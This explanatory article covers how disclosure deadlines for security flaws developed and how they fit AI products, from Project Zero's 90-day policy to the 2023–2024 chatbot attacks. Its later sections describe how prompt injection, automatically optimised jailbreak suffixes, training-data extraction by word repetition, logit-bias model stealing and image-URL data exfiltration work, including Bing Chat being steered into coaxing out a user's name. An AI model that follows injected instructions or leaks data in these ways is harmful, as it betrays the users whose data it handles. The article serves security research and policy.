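# Disclosure deadlines and publication timing disputes between AI vendors and security researchers

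## What vulnerability disclosure is and what AI products change

Vulnerability disclosure is the process of reporting a product's security flaws to its maker and eventually to the public. Usually the finder reports the flaw privately, the maker fixes it, and the details then become public, often with a deadline of about 90 days. The practice was developed for conventional software and only partly fits AI products.

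A web browser might set aside a fixed amount of memory for a piece of text without checking the text's length. If an attacker sends a longer text, the excess spills into neighbouring memory, and the computer may run it as instructions. The browser's maker can add the missing check in a new version, which removes the bug from every machine that installs it. Flaws in AI products can be harder to fix. For example, a stranger might email someone whose AI assistant reads their messages, and the email might tell the assistant to forward the user's files. If the assistant does so, it has fallen for prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that an AI system follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. The maker can block the reported wording, but a stranger who words the request differently may still get the files.

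### Who takes part, and in what order

*Understanding CVD* gives a standard list of the roles in disclosure. It comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. The finder discovers the flaw and usually reports it. The vendor made or maintains the product. The deployer, who is the user at home and usually the IT department in a company, has to install the patch. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, helps the others contact each other and is most useful when one flaw affects several vendors. One organisation can hold several roles, and a cloud provider may well be both vendor and deployer. Attackers have no role in the process, but arguments about timing centre on them. CERT/CC describes the aim as giving defenders the means to act without giving attackers an advantage.

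A recent guide to the order of events is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The finder sends a report, ideally with a small demonstration of the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report, which CISA suggests doing within two or three business days. The vendor's staff then triage it, checking whether the flaw is real, how much harm it could do and how soon they must deal with it. Developers write a fix, and CISA recommends showing it to the finder, who can test whether it works. The vendor publishes an advisory, a notice to customers about which versions have the flaw, how serious it is and what to do about it. The vendor and finder often agree on the date when the details become public.

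An advisory normally carries a CVE identifier, a unique public number for a vulnerability under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these numbers, and a vendor can be the CNA for its own products. Some vendors fix a flaw and never mention it. CISA advises against such silent fixes because far fewer customers install an update if they don't know it fixes a vulnerability.

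At triage, a vendor may rule a report won't-fix, meaning that it considers the reported behaviour intended, out of scope or not worth changing. AI vendors differ a good deal in what they accept. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no disclosure channel. They reported an in-scope rate of 71 percent for prompt injection and 27 percent for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards are meant to block. One likely reason for the gap is that users jailbreak their own sessions, whereas a prompt injection lets a stranger reach somebody else's data.

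Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and agreeing when to publish it, usually after a fix. Many people call this "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC avoids the phrase because vendors consider it irresponsible to publish without a patch, while finders consider it irresponsible to patch slowly. An embargo is the period in which those who know of the flaw agree to keep it secret. A finder can limit the embargo by setting a disclosure deadline, the date on which publication goes ahead whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw. Full disclosure means publishing the technical details without waiting for a fix or the vendor's consent.

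Vendors also encourage private reporting through bug bounties and safe harbors. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws under the vendor's terms. A safe harbor is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. This matters because probing someone else's system can break anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

### Instance fixes and class fixes

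The browser's new length check stops every overlong text at that spot, whatever the text contains. This is a class fix, because it removes the weakness behind all attacks of that kind. Blocking one malicious sentence in an email is an instance fix, which stops one reported attack but leaves the weakness in place. Class fixes vary in scope. CISA asks developers who have fixed one bug to look for others of the same class elsewhere in the product, and a programming language that checks lengths automatically removes the problem from a whole program.

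Many of the major class fixes worked by keeping commands separate from data. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, gives the telephone network as an example. Callers could once control the switches by whistling into the phone, because control signals and voices travelled on the same line. A redesign in the 1980s moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling no longer worked. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, has a similar fix. Programmers can give the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so it never runs the text as a command. But this fix spread slowly. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recalled in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that a decade of break-ins and leaks came before better defaults made the attack rare.

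Many fixes for prompt injection block only a single instance of it. For example, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from altering web links after researchers showed that injected text could make it leak data through them. Researchers at the security company that reported the leak later bypassed the new rule completely, according to Radware's *ZombieAgent*. Filters that look for known phrases have the same problem on a larger scale, and David C warns developers against them because attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

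A class fix would have to separate instructions from data inside the language model, which has no built-in way to do this. The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email as one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers label the parts, but the labels are also input, and the model has only learned in training to give them some weight. Labels and written warnings are therefore useful, but they are not a hard security boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also notes.

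*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives clearer evidence that role labels have little effect on how models interpret text. The researchers put identical passages of web text in the labels for five roles, such as the user, an outside tool and the model's own private reasoning. For several models, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which label it had seen. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. The model was going by how the text sounded, so passages in the style of its reasoning scored 85 percent as reasoning with the correct labels, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent when every word carried the user's label.

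That result came from one conversation in one model, but the same measure also predicted real attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2 percent where the confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. They argue that current defences mostly teach models to recognise attacks they have already seen. If so, a vendor that retrains its model on last month's reports is only fixing many individual instances.

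Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and offer a proof that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a model. Part of it is easy to state. Imagine an ideal guesser who sees one of the vectors by which the model represents text and must decide whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with even odds at the start. The guesser's error rate is

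error = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the vectors from the two sources differ in their distribution. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 the guesser is wrong 5 percent of the time, and only at exactly 1 does the error disappear. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides whether to refuse a request or use a tool, and that no finite amount of training can cover the endless ways of encoding one message.

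The overlap is certain where text enters the model, because a word like "write" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the network, the vectors depend on context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there without proving it. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible, but the theorem is less surprising than it first looks. It also applies only to perfect prevention and does not limit how rare successful attacks could become.

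The result does not apply to designs that enforce the separation outside the model. For example, a separate program can decide whether the assistant may use a tool, however persuasive the email was. David C recommends such safeguards and passes on a simple rule that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then not forward the user's files, because the stranger could not, but it also could not do much of what people want from an email assistant. The nearest thing to a fix for the whole class of vulnerabilities is therefore to limit what the product is allowed to do, which is harder for a vendor to ship than adding a missing length check.

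### What a deadline takes for granted

Some people think AI flaws don't need their own disclosure rules. Piao and colleagues describe an outcome-based view, on which a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it passes through a database or a language model. This view seems right about what belongs in a report, but it doesn't settle the timing, because a deadline depends on what can happen after the report arrives. A deadline protects users only if the flaw has a known owner, the owner can finish a fix, users can install it, and the flaw stays secret until they can.

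Vulnerability disclosure assumes that a flaw has an owner who can receive the report. People rarely state this assumption for conventional software, where a browser bug goes to the browser's maker. CERT/CC describes an exception from machine learning in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017, since revised online). Every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step, could be fooled by deliberately altered inputs. CERT/CC could write to the inventors of the method, who had deployed nothing, or to everyone who had built on it, whom it could not identify. Today's AI products also strain the assumption, because one weakness can affect many companies' models. The finder has to notify each company separately, since *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that recipients do not pass reports on by default.

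A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a vendor when the flaw can be fully fixed, because a vendor that has shipped nothing by the deadline is clearly late. With a prompt injection, the vendor may retrain the model, filter its inputs and restrict what it can do, but still have the weakness when a 90-day deadline expires.

Publication is also meant to prompt users to act. CERT/CC notes that users of installed software often install a patch some time after its release, and a public advisory gives them a reason to hurry. Many AI products are instead hosted services, which run on the vendor's servers, so only the vendor can change them. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) observes that their users cannot easily tell which version they are using or reproduce a flaw once it is gone. Hosting could justify a shorter deadline, because a vendor that can repair its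 servers for everyone at once needs less time than one whose customers must each install a patch. But customers of a hosted service have nothing to install, and they may most need to learn from an advisory whether anyone took their data before the repair.

CISA warns that attackers may discover a flaw on their own during a long embargo, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. AI products increase both risks. An unfinished fix prolongs the embargo, a shared weakness brings more companies into it, and anyone with access to a chatbot might stumble on an attack written in ordinary language.

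## How the 90-day deadline became the norm, 1988 to 2022

Stahie (2021) pointed out in *Google's Project Zero Changes the 90-Day Disclosure Policy* that no official rule sets how long security researchers should wait before they publish. The 90-day wait spread mainly because Google used it. The first written deadlines were much shorter and came out of a long dispute over whether researchers should wait for vendors at all.

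### Five days, 45 days and a bug a day

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure since it opened in 1988, but finders never agreed that they had to wait for vendors before publishing. Supporters of full disclosure believed that it made vendors release updates faster. Most vendors wanted finders to withhold details until a patch was ready. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) describes this split, with finders at every point between the two positions.

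A hacker known as rain forest puppy wrote what the University of Fribourg lists as the first attempt to formalise the disclosure process. In *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, posted to the security mailing list Bugtraq in June 2000, rain forest puppy explained that vendors kept complaining that they had had no chance to respond, or citing an "unwritten" standard of so many days' notice. Rain forest puppy therefore wrote down a standard to follow personally, without pressing others to adopt it.

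The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, came out that October. It gave vendors a more flexible timetable than the first version but had stricter rules on communication. A finder could publish if the vendor went more than five working days without any contact, according to the clauses reproduced by the open-source learning platform ILIAS. A vendor that sent regular updates and gave feasible reasons for delay could take much longer than that to produce a patch and still expect the finder to wait.

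CERT/CC (2000) announced on the same mailing list on 3 October 2000 that, from 9 October, it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. A vendor could no longer delay publication by answering its email. According to Government Technology, CERT/CC would still not publish exploits, the working code that shows how to use a flaw. RFPolicy had let the finder decide whether to publish them.

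CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline but lists reasons to publish earlier or later, including active attacks, unusually serious or trivial threats, and flaws whose repair would require changing an established standard. The last reason is an early acknowledgment that a fixed deadline suits a mistake in one product better than a weakness in a design that many products share.

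Some researchers skipped deadlines. HD Moore, creator of the hacking toolkit Metasploit, had been testing web browsers with fuzzers, which feed a program systematically altered data to see what breaks. The Register (2006) reported that Moore first warned software makers about what attackers could do with such tools and found the response slow. He then published one browser bug a day throughout July 2006. Schneier on Security's *A Month of Browser Bugs* (2006) gives the final count as 31 bugs, 25 of them in Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

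Moore told readers that he wanted to raise awareness of the kinds of bugs in modern browsers, according to CIO's *After feud, researcher promises daily browser bugs*. He still limited what he published, choosing demonstrations that did not give readers a direct way to run their own code on a victim's computer. The Month of AI Bugs revived the format in August 2025.

In 2010, Microsoft replaced the phrase "responsible disclosure", which it had promoted, with "coordinated disclosure". The new name was less insulting to finders who published early, but Microsoft still wanted them to wait for the patch.

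### Google's 90 days and the dispute of January 2015

Google started Project Zero in 2014 as a team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Its researchers had previously let vendors set the timing of disclosure for more than a decade. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed. The team therefore gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw and published the details when the time ran out, or sooner if a patch came out. Google (2015) called this a middle-of-the-road choice between CERT/CC's 45 days and the 120 days of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers. Yahoo also used a 90-day deadline.

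Project Zero clashed with Microsoft within months. In October 2014 it privately reported a Windows flaw that could give a user higher privileges than they should have. According to Naked Security (2015), the fault was in how Windows handled user profiles at log-on. Microsoft scheduled a fix for Tuesday 13 January 2015, its regular monthly date for security updates, and asked Google to wait until then. The 90 days ran out first, and Project Zero published the details with sample code on Sunday 11 January. This was the second time Project Zero had published a Microsoft flaw before the patch, and it did the same to Apple less than two weeks later, according to eWeek.

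Chris Betz, a senior director at Microsoft's security response centre, replied the same day in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015), writing that holding to the date felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". Betz argued that most customers can do nothing about a flaw except install the vendor's update, so publishing before the update exists mainly helps criminals. A single deadline also doesn't account for how much fixes differ in difficulty. Repairing an online service differs from repairing a decade-old platform on which tens of thousands of people have built applications.

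Betz also claimed that, across the industry, attackers exploited almost none of the privately reported flaws before they were fixed and very few afterwards, while the record was far worse for flaws made public before a fix. Microsoft gave no figures to support this. With them, the claim would be strong evidence, although private reporting would still tend to look safer than it is because attacks through a secret flaw are hard to notice.

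Google defended its deadline on the grounds that delay harms users. In February 2015 it argued that attackers invest much more in finding flaws than defenders do, so skilled attackers often already know about a flaw in a prominent product when a defender reports it. Project Zero has since said that it regularly sees such "bug collisions". If that is right, an embargo protects users less than it seems to, and attackers harm some users unnoticed while the vendor delays a fix.

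Google also said it would treat all vendors alike, including itself. This matters to the two-day question because if Google extended the deadline whenever a patch was nearly ready, many more vendors would soon reach the deadline with unfinished patches. Project Zero made only two exceptions in its first five years, according to a post by team member Tim Willis (2020).

Project Zero also denies that publishing a few unpatched flaws helps attackers much. It argues that a real attack needs several flaws, that a typical report covers only one, and that someone able to supply the others could usually find a substitute for it. Like Betz, the team offers no figures for this, and it concedes that opportunists prefer published bugs that need little further work, such as design flaws and logic errors. Many prompt injections are like this, since the demonstration is often a complete attack in ordinary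 language. This part of Google's defence therefore applies poorly to AI products.

Outside commentators also disagreed. Errata Security's *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015) accuses Microsoft of hypocrisy because it had used its commercial power a decade earlier to force a self-serving disclosure policy on the industry. Microsoft's own rules also let it publish an advisory about another company's unpatched flaw if that company would not discuss it. Graham Cluley's *Google says it will be (a little) less evil over vulnerability disclosure* questions why putting pressure on a vendor has to include giving attackers working code. Cluley's objection is a good one, because a finder could announce a missed deadline and hold the code back for a while. Project Zero replies that defenders use the code to test patches and detect attacks, and that attackers can rarely use it as it stands.

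In February 2015 Google relaxed its deadline policy. If a vendor committed before the deadline to releasing a patch on a specific day within the following 14 days, Google would wait for it. Google also stopped letting deadlines expire on weekends and US public holidays. Both changes would have applied to the Windows flaw. At the same time, Google extended the 90-day policy from Project Zero to the rest of the company and invited other researchers to copy it word for word.

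### Whether the deadline made vendors faster

Google's first figures showed that vendors had fixed 154 Project Zero bugs by February 2015, 85 percent of them within 90 days. For the 73 bugs filed and fixed since 1 October 2014, the share was 95 percent. The second figure favors quick fixes because Google counted only bugs that vendors had already fixed, and fewer than five months had passed since October, which left little time for slow fixes to be included.

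Schoen (2022), a later post from the team, covers 376 reports from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them and declined to fix 14, with 11 still open. Of the 346 fixed bugs that Schoen broke down by timing, vendors fixed 294 by day 90, 34 during the grace period and 18 after it. Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix a bug, Google 44, Apple 69 and Microsoft 83. Oracle averaged 109 days and missed four of seven deadlines, though seven bugs are too few to conclude much about Oracle.

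From February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 bugs within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. The team reports that 96.9 percent were fixed under deadline, which includes fixes made in the grace period. The share fixed within a strict 90 days was about 85 percent over the whole decade, as it was in 2015 and in 2019 to 2021.

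Average times fell from 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. With the mix of vendors held at its 2019 level, about two thirds of the fall comes from the smaller vendors that Schoen groups as "others", whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. Schoen warns that this may only reflect a change in which products the team studied. Apple's average fell by seven days and Microsoft's by nine, while Google's rose by four.

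None of these figures comes with a comparison group of similar bugs reported without a deadline. The best evidence is that the same researchers remember fixes taking six months before 2014, while fixes averaged two months afterwards. Project Zero adds that one vendor answered reports about the same product 40 percent faster over seven years, and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. Deadlines probably caused some of these large changes, though companies were also getting better at shipping updates for other reasons.

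Project Zero understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over others that carry no deadline. To the extent that they do, a deadline speeds up work on one bug by delaying work on another, and figures based only on Project Zero's bugs overstate the gain to users.

### What a deadline does to total harm

Economists had studied disclosure deadlines before Google chose 90 days. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public-minded body such as CERT/CC that sets a "protected period" before publication, and a vendor that then decides when to release a patch. Customers bear much of the damage from attacks, so the vendor typically patches later than would be best for society. The public body can reduce the total damage by shortening the protected period, which pushes the vendor to work faster. Arora and colleagues also found that a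 longer period does not always produce a better patch, which weakens a common argument for giving vendors more time. Their model supports having a deadline, but not 90 days in particular.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a flaw does 1 unit of harm a day while it is secret, 10 a day once it is public but unpatched, and none once the vendor patches it. Without a deadline, the vendor patches it on day 200.

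| Case | Day the details become public | Day of the patch | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Deadline met | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Patch in the grace period, details withheld | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| Deadline missed by 11 days | 90 | 101 | 200 |
| Deadline missed by 60 days | 90 | 150 | 690 |

A deadline that brings the patch forward to day 85 saves more than half the harm. If the vendor overruns, the total after day 90 is

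harm = 90 + 10 × (patch day − 90)

which reaches 200 on day 101. After that, users would have been better off with no deadline and a patch on day 200. A single bad overrun can also outweigh several successes. If some vendors patch on day 85 and the rest on day 150, the policy does good on average only while fewer than about 19 percent of them overrun. Project Zero's record of roughly 3 percent published without a patch is comfortably below that.

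Much of the 2015 dispute is over the assumption that a public flaw does 10 times as much daily harm as a secret one. If the multiple is *m* instead, the break-even day is 90 + 110/*m*. Betz thought *m* was large, while Project Zero thinks it is close to 1, which would let the vendor overrun until about day 200 before the deadline did any net harm. For the Windows flaw, the stakes were small on either view. Even at 10 times the daily harm, two days of public exposure bring the total to 110, compared with 92 if Google had waited, and both are far below the break-even total of 200.

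The model leaves out several factors. Secret harm is zero if nobody else has found the flaw and may be severe if a skilled attacker has. Publication can help defenders, who may switch off a vulnerable feature or watch for attacks, and this would lower the 10. If the finder enforces a deadline that the vendor misses, the vendor may fix its next bug faster, but the total for the first bug doesn't include that benefit. A rushed patch may fail. Harm can also continue after a patch is released, because users still have to install it.

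Another assumption of the model is that a patch eventually arrives. For a flaw like prompt injection, which may remain after every update, the net effect of publication depends on how much it raises the remaining harm and for how long.

### Thirty days for users to install the patch

In 2020, Project Zero addressed two of those omissions, poor patches and slow installation. Willis wrote that vendors too often "papered over the cracks" of a reported bug without treating its cause, so attackers could revive an exploit with minor changes. He worried that the team's pressure for speed made this worse. So for a year, Project Zero waited the full 90 days before publishing, even if the vendor patched sooner. A vendor that patched on day 20 would have 70 more days to check for related bugs and get its users to update.

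The trial disappointed the team. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how quickly vendors developed patches, and vendors still complained that details came out before most users had updated. This is hard to reconcile with Schoen's averages, which fell by 13 days between 2019 and 2020, the largest drop in the series. But Microsoft's average rose slightly in the same year and the number of bugs more than halved, so the change in the average may be weak evidence about vendors' behaviour.

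From April 2021, Project Zero used a rule known as 90+30, which gives a vendor 90 days to release a patch. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch. Otherwise, it publishes them when the 90 days end. If the vendor releases a patch during a grace period after day 90, the extra days count toward the 30, so a flaw patched on day 100 becomes public on day 120. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the first period is seven days instead of 90.

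Willis called the extra month a slight regression for rapid publication and hoped to shorten both periods, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022. The standard deadline was still 90 days in July 2025, when Willis (2025) announced a trial of telling the public within a week that a report exists.

The 30 days make sense only for software that users install. Delivery also took up most of the wait before a patch's release in Schoen's data on three open-source browsers. Developers took an average of nine days to write a patch and publish it in the source code, then another 37 days to include it in a release. A hosted service avoids much of that second stage, so 90 days is generous for an ordinary bug in such a service.

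Two lesser-known parts of Project Zero's policy would be hard on AI vendors. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, the team stops treating it as a vulnerability and publishes the details immediately. If the team finds a variant of a bug it has already reported, it adds the variant to the existing report, which may already be public, with no new deadline. This rule penalizes careless patching when the bug is something like a missing length check, but applied to prompt injection, it could make every successful rewording of a known attack public on the day someone found it.

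By the 2021 change, other organisations had adopted their own deadlines. The *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, urges all researchers to set time limits and credits CERT/CC, Facebook, Google, rain forest puppy and the Zero Day Initiative as its models. In May 2026, Tech Brew still described 90 days as the typical allowance.

### Machine-learning research without embargoes

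Before 2023, machine-learning researchers mostly stayed outside this system and commonly published attacks on models as ordinary academic papers, without an embargo. Cattell and colleagues describe the reporting of flaws in machine learning as largely ad hoc, though they did not count embargoes. The CVE catalogue fits that description. Conventional bugs in machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch received identifiers, but Cattell and colleagues name only two identifiers for machine-learning systems themselves.

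One of the two, from 2019, concerned Proofpoint's email security system. An outsider who collected enough of its classification scores could train a copycat model and use it to look for ways to evade the original. The other, from 2023, let an attacker run code through a product built on a language model. The security company Skylight Cyber found a weakness in Cylance's malware detector in 2019. CERT/CC published a note about it, but the flaw never received a CVE identifier.

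Many academic attacks had no obvious vendor to notify. People also expect models to make mistakes. A spam filter will miss some spam, and a report of one missed email may lead only to a small addition to the training data. Cattell and colleagues argue that a report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way around the filter.

It may be hard to say when the vendor's work is done. Project Zero marks a bug as "Fixed" in its tracker once users can get the patch. It is much less clear whether a spam filter counts as fixed if it used to miss a certain trick half the time and now misses it one time in twenty.

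## The first embargoes on attacks against chatbots, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 machine-learning researchers began to warn vendors before publishing attacks on chatbots, and some used the 90-day deadline from conventional software. Google probably influenced this directly. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind co-wrote three of the best-known papers of the period, two of which gave vendors 90 days. Google had applied that deadline across the company since 2015.

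The results depended on what the vendor could change. Sometimes it could end an attack by changing the interface around the model, such as the settings available to developers or the images that a chat window would load. In other cases it could only block the prompts that researchers had reported, and people soon found others.

### Injected instructions and jailbreak suffixes

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) coined the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*, first posted in February 2023, for attacks planted in a web page or email that a chatbot reads for its user. They tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, among other targets, by hiding instructions in web pages stored on their own computers, so that no real user would come across them. Bing Chat ended the session if a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar text when it came from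 a page. In one test, the hidden text got Bing Chat to coax a user into giving their name and then offer a link containing the name, which would have sent it to an attacker.

Greshake and colleagues told OpenAI and Microsoft about the attacks, but they give no date for the report and mention no deadline. They weren't sure they had found a new vulnerability, and called the question a "grey area" because people already knew that prompts could steer a model. They published all their prompts, arguing that users should know the risk and that a clear-cut defence would be hard to find. An embargo would have given little protection, since their first attempt at writing a prompt often worked.

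The paper compares vendors' fixes for jailbreaks to a game of Whack-A-Mole, and the comparison also fits their fixes for prompt injection. Researchers at the security company Tenable later wrote that prompt injection "probably won't be fixed systematically in the near future", according to ThreatCluster's *Researchers trick ChatGPT into prompt injecting itself*. In November 2025 Google listed data theft through prompt injection among the "known issues" of its new coding tool, Antigravity. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about the subject, noted that Google was working on these issues but would not pay for reports of them.

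*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) showed that a computer could find jailbreaks automatically. The team's program adds a suffix of filler text to a request that the model should refuse, then changes the suffix one token at a time to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. The program needs access to a model's internals, so the team ran it on models that anyone can download. The suffixes it found also worked on closed chatbots. Across 388 harmful requests, at least one suffix succeeded 87 percent of the time on GPT-3.5, 66 percent on Google's PaLM 2 and 47 percent on GPT-4, but only 2 percent on Anthropic's Claude 2.

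Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, again without saying how long before. They expected this to stop the examples printed in the paper from working. They doubted that anyone could adequately solve the underlying problem, and they released their code. Blocking a printed suffix is an instance fix, because an attacker can run the code again to get a new one. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and got nearly all of them through.

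A longer embargo might have given vendors time to train more resistant models, but ninety days would hardly have been enough. The newer models in the study resisted better, which is some evidence that more time would have helped, though Zou and colleagues warn against reading too much into it. One of the open models was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may have made the suffixes unusually effective against GPT-3.5, and a filter in front of Claude may have lowered the attack's success rate against it. The researchers also point to image recognition, where, after about a decade of work on a similar problem, the best defences were slow, reduced accuracy and stopped only narrow kinds of attack.

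### Ninety days for ChatGPT's training data

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave OpenAI an explicit deadline for the attack described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They had found that when asked to repeat one word endlessly, ChatGPT eventually stopped and produced other text. Some of this text was copied word for word from its training data, including real contact details. The team recovered more than ten thousand passages with $200 of queries and estimated that a bigger budget would yield over ten times as many.

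The team gives the dates in a blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, and on 31 July the team realised that the text matched a public training dataset. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later.

The embargo kept secret that the trick's output was training data, but the trick itself was already public. Several other people had found it in early August, before OpenAI had the draft, and at least one of them had posted it on Twitter. Like Nasr's team at first, they did not realise what the output was.

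Candid.Technology's *OpenAI restricts repeating words to counter divergence attack* reports that OpenAI restricted requests for endless repetition after the paper came out. The file-storage company Dropbox saw the filter on 4 January 2024, and its *Bye Bye Bye* describes it as the first such control the company had observed. If OpenAI had no earlier control, it let the 90 days pass without a visible fix and acted only after the attack was public.

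The filter looked for repeats of a single token. Dropbox repeated sequences of several tokens instead, and extracted training data from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This was evidence against Nasr and colleagues' belief that the attack was specific to GPT-3.5. Dropbox reported the new versions of the attack to OpenAI that January, and OpenAI confirmed and patched them, according to a summary by the software company ZenML.

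Nasr's team had warned in their blog post that a filter on repeated words would stop one exploit without fixing the underlying vulnerability. ChatGPT had memorised much of its training data and could stop behaving as its later training had taught it to. Fixing the vulnerability would probably require a model that memorises less, which a vendor can't produce by spending a few weeks adjusting the old one. An advisory would not have helped the people whose contact details were in the data, as they had nothing to update and may never have used ChatGPT.

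Later tests suggest that the weakness remains but yields much less training data. When Nasr and colleagues tried the attack on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, 44 percent of 3,750 responses switched to other text, but only 0.35 percent of the tokens in that text were verbatim training data. In the strongest 2023 attack on ChatGPT, copied passages made up over 5 percent of the output, though the models and tests differed, so the comparison is rough. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) describes a way past the filters on vendors' models. The paper reports the same behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Flash, while OpenAI's GPT-5-mini kept repeating the word. The researchers did not try to extract data, which they judged too costly to be practical.

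### Model stealing and a change of settings

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, reported a flaw that suited a deadline much better. It lay in the programming interfaces that let developers send queries to a vendor's model. To choose its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score:

scores = W · g(prompt)

Here g(prompt) is a list of *h* numbers that the model computes from the prompt, and W is the matrix in its final layer, which turns them into a score for each token. The scores can therefore vary in at most *h* independent directions, typically a few thousand, even though GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects more than *h* full sets of scores can count the directions and learn *h*, which vendors keep secret because it can help others estimate a model's size. The same data can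 be used to recover W, up to a change of coordinates.

Vendors did not hand out full sets of scores. But OpenAI gave developers the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and also let them add a bias to the score of any token they chose. A large bias B could push an unlikely token *i* into the top five. Its original score relative to the likeliest token, R, was then

score(*i*) − score(R) = logprob(*i*) − logprob(R) − B

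The team could reconstruct every score by working through the vocabulary a few tokens at a time. They recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. Learning the hidden dimension, *h*, of GPT-3.5-turbo cost between $200 and $800, depending on the version.

According to the accompanying blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team had known the method since 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They built a demonstration in November and notified vendors in December, including some whose products were not vulnerable. OpenAI gave permission before they attacked its models. Google changed its interface after the 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the team published later that month. They deleted the data they had taken and, at OpenAI's request, left the value of *h* for GPT-3.5-turbo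 out of the paper.

Both vendors limited how developers could use biases and log probabilities in the same query. The attack remained possible but became much more expensive. Carlini and colleagues estimate that it is ten times cheaper with both features, and they had already worked out versions that need only the bias. The best of these took about 15 times as many queries per score.

Removing the bias setting would have ended the attack as Carlini and colleagues described it. Anthropic had never offered the setting, so it had nothing to fix. OpenAI and Google had a reason to keep it because developers use it, for example, to limit a model's output to permitted words. The researchers suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would have stopped the attack and preserved some of those uses. They also warned that other settings might leak the same scores.

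An estimate of the number that OpenAI wanted to keep secret was published almost at once. *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024), dated 14 March, put it at about 4,096. Its authors had discovered the same flaw independently of Carlini and colleagues, who took this as a sign that malicious actors would probably have found it too. The independent discovery supports the decision by Carlini's group to publish once vendors had changed their interfaces.

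### ChatGPT's image leak

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported a flaw in ChatGPT that combined prompt injection with a weakness in the interface, which could display images from any website. Injected text could make ChatGPT show an image from an attacker's server, with part of the conversation written into the image's web address. When the user's browser fetched the image, it sent that address, including the conversation text, to the attacker without the user clicking on anything.

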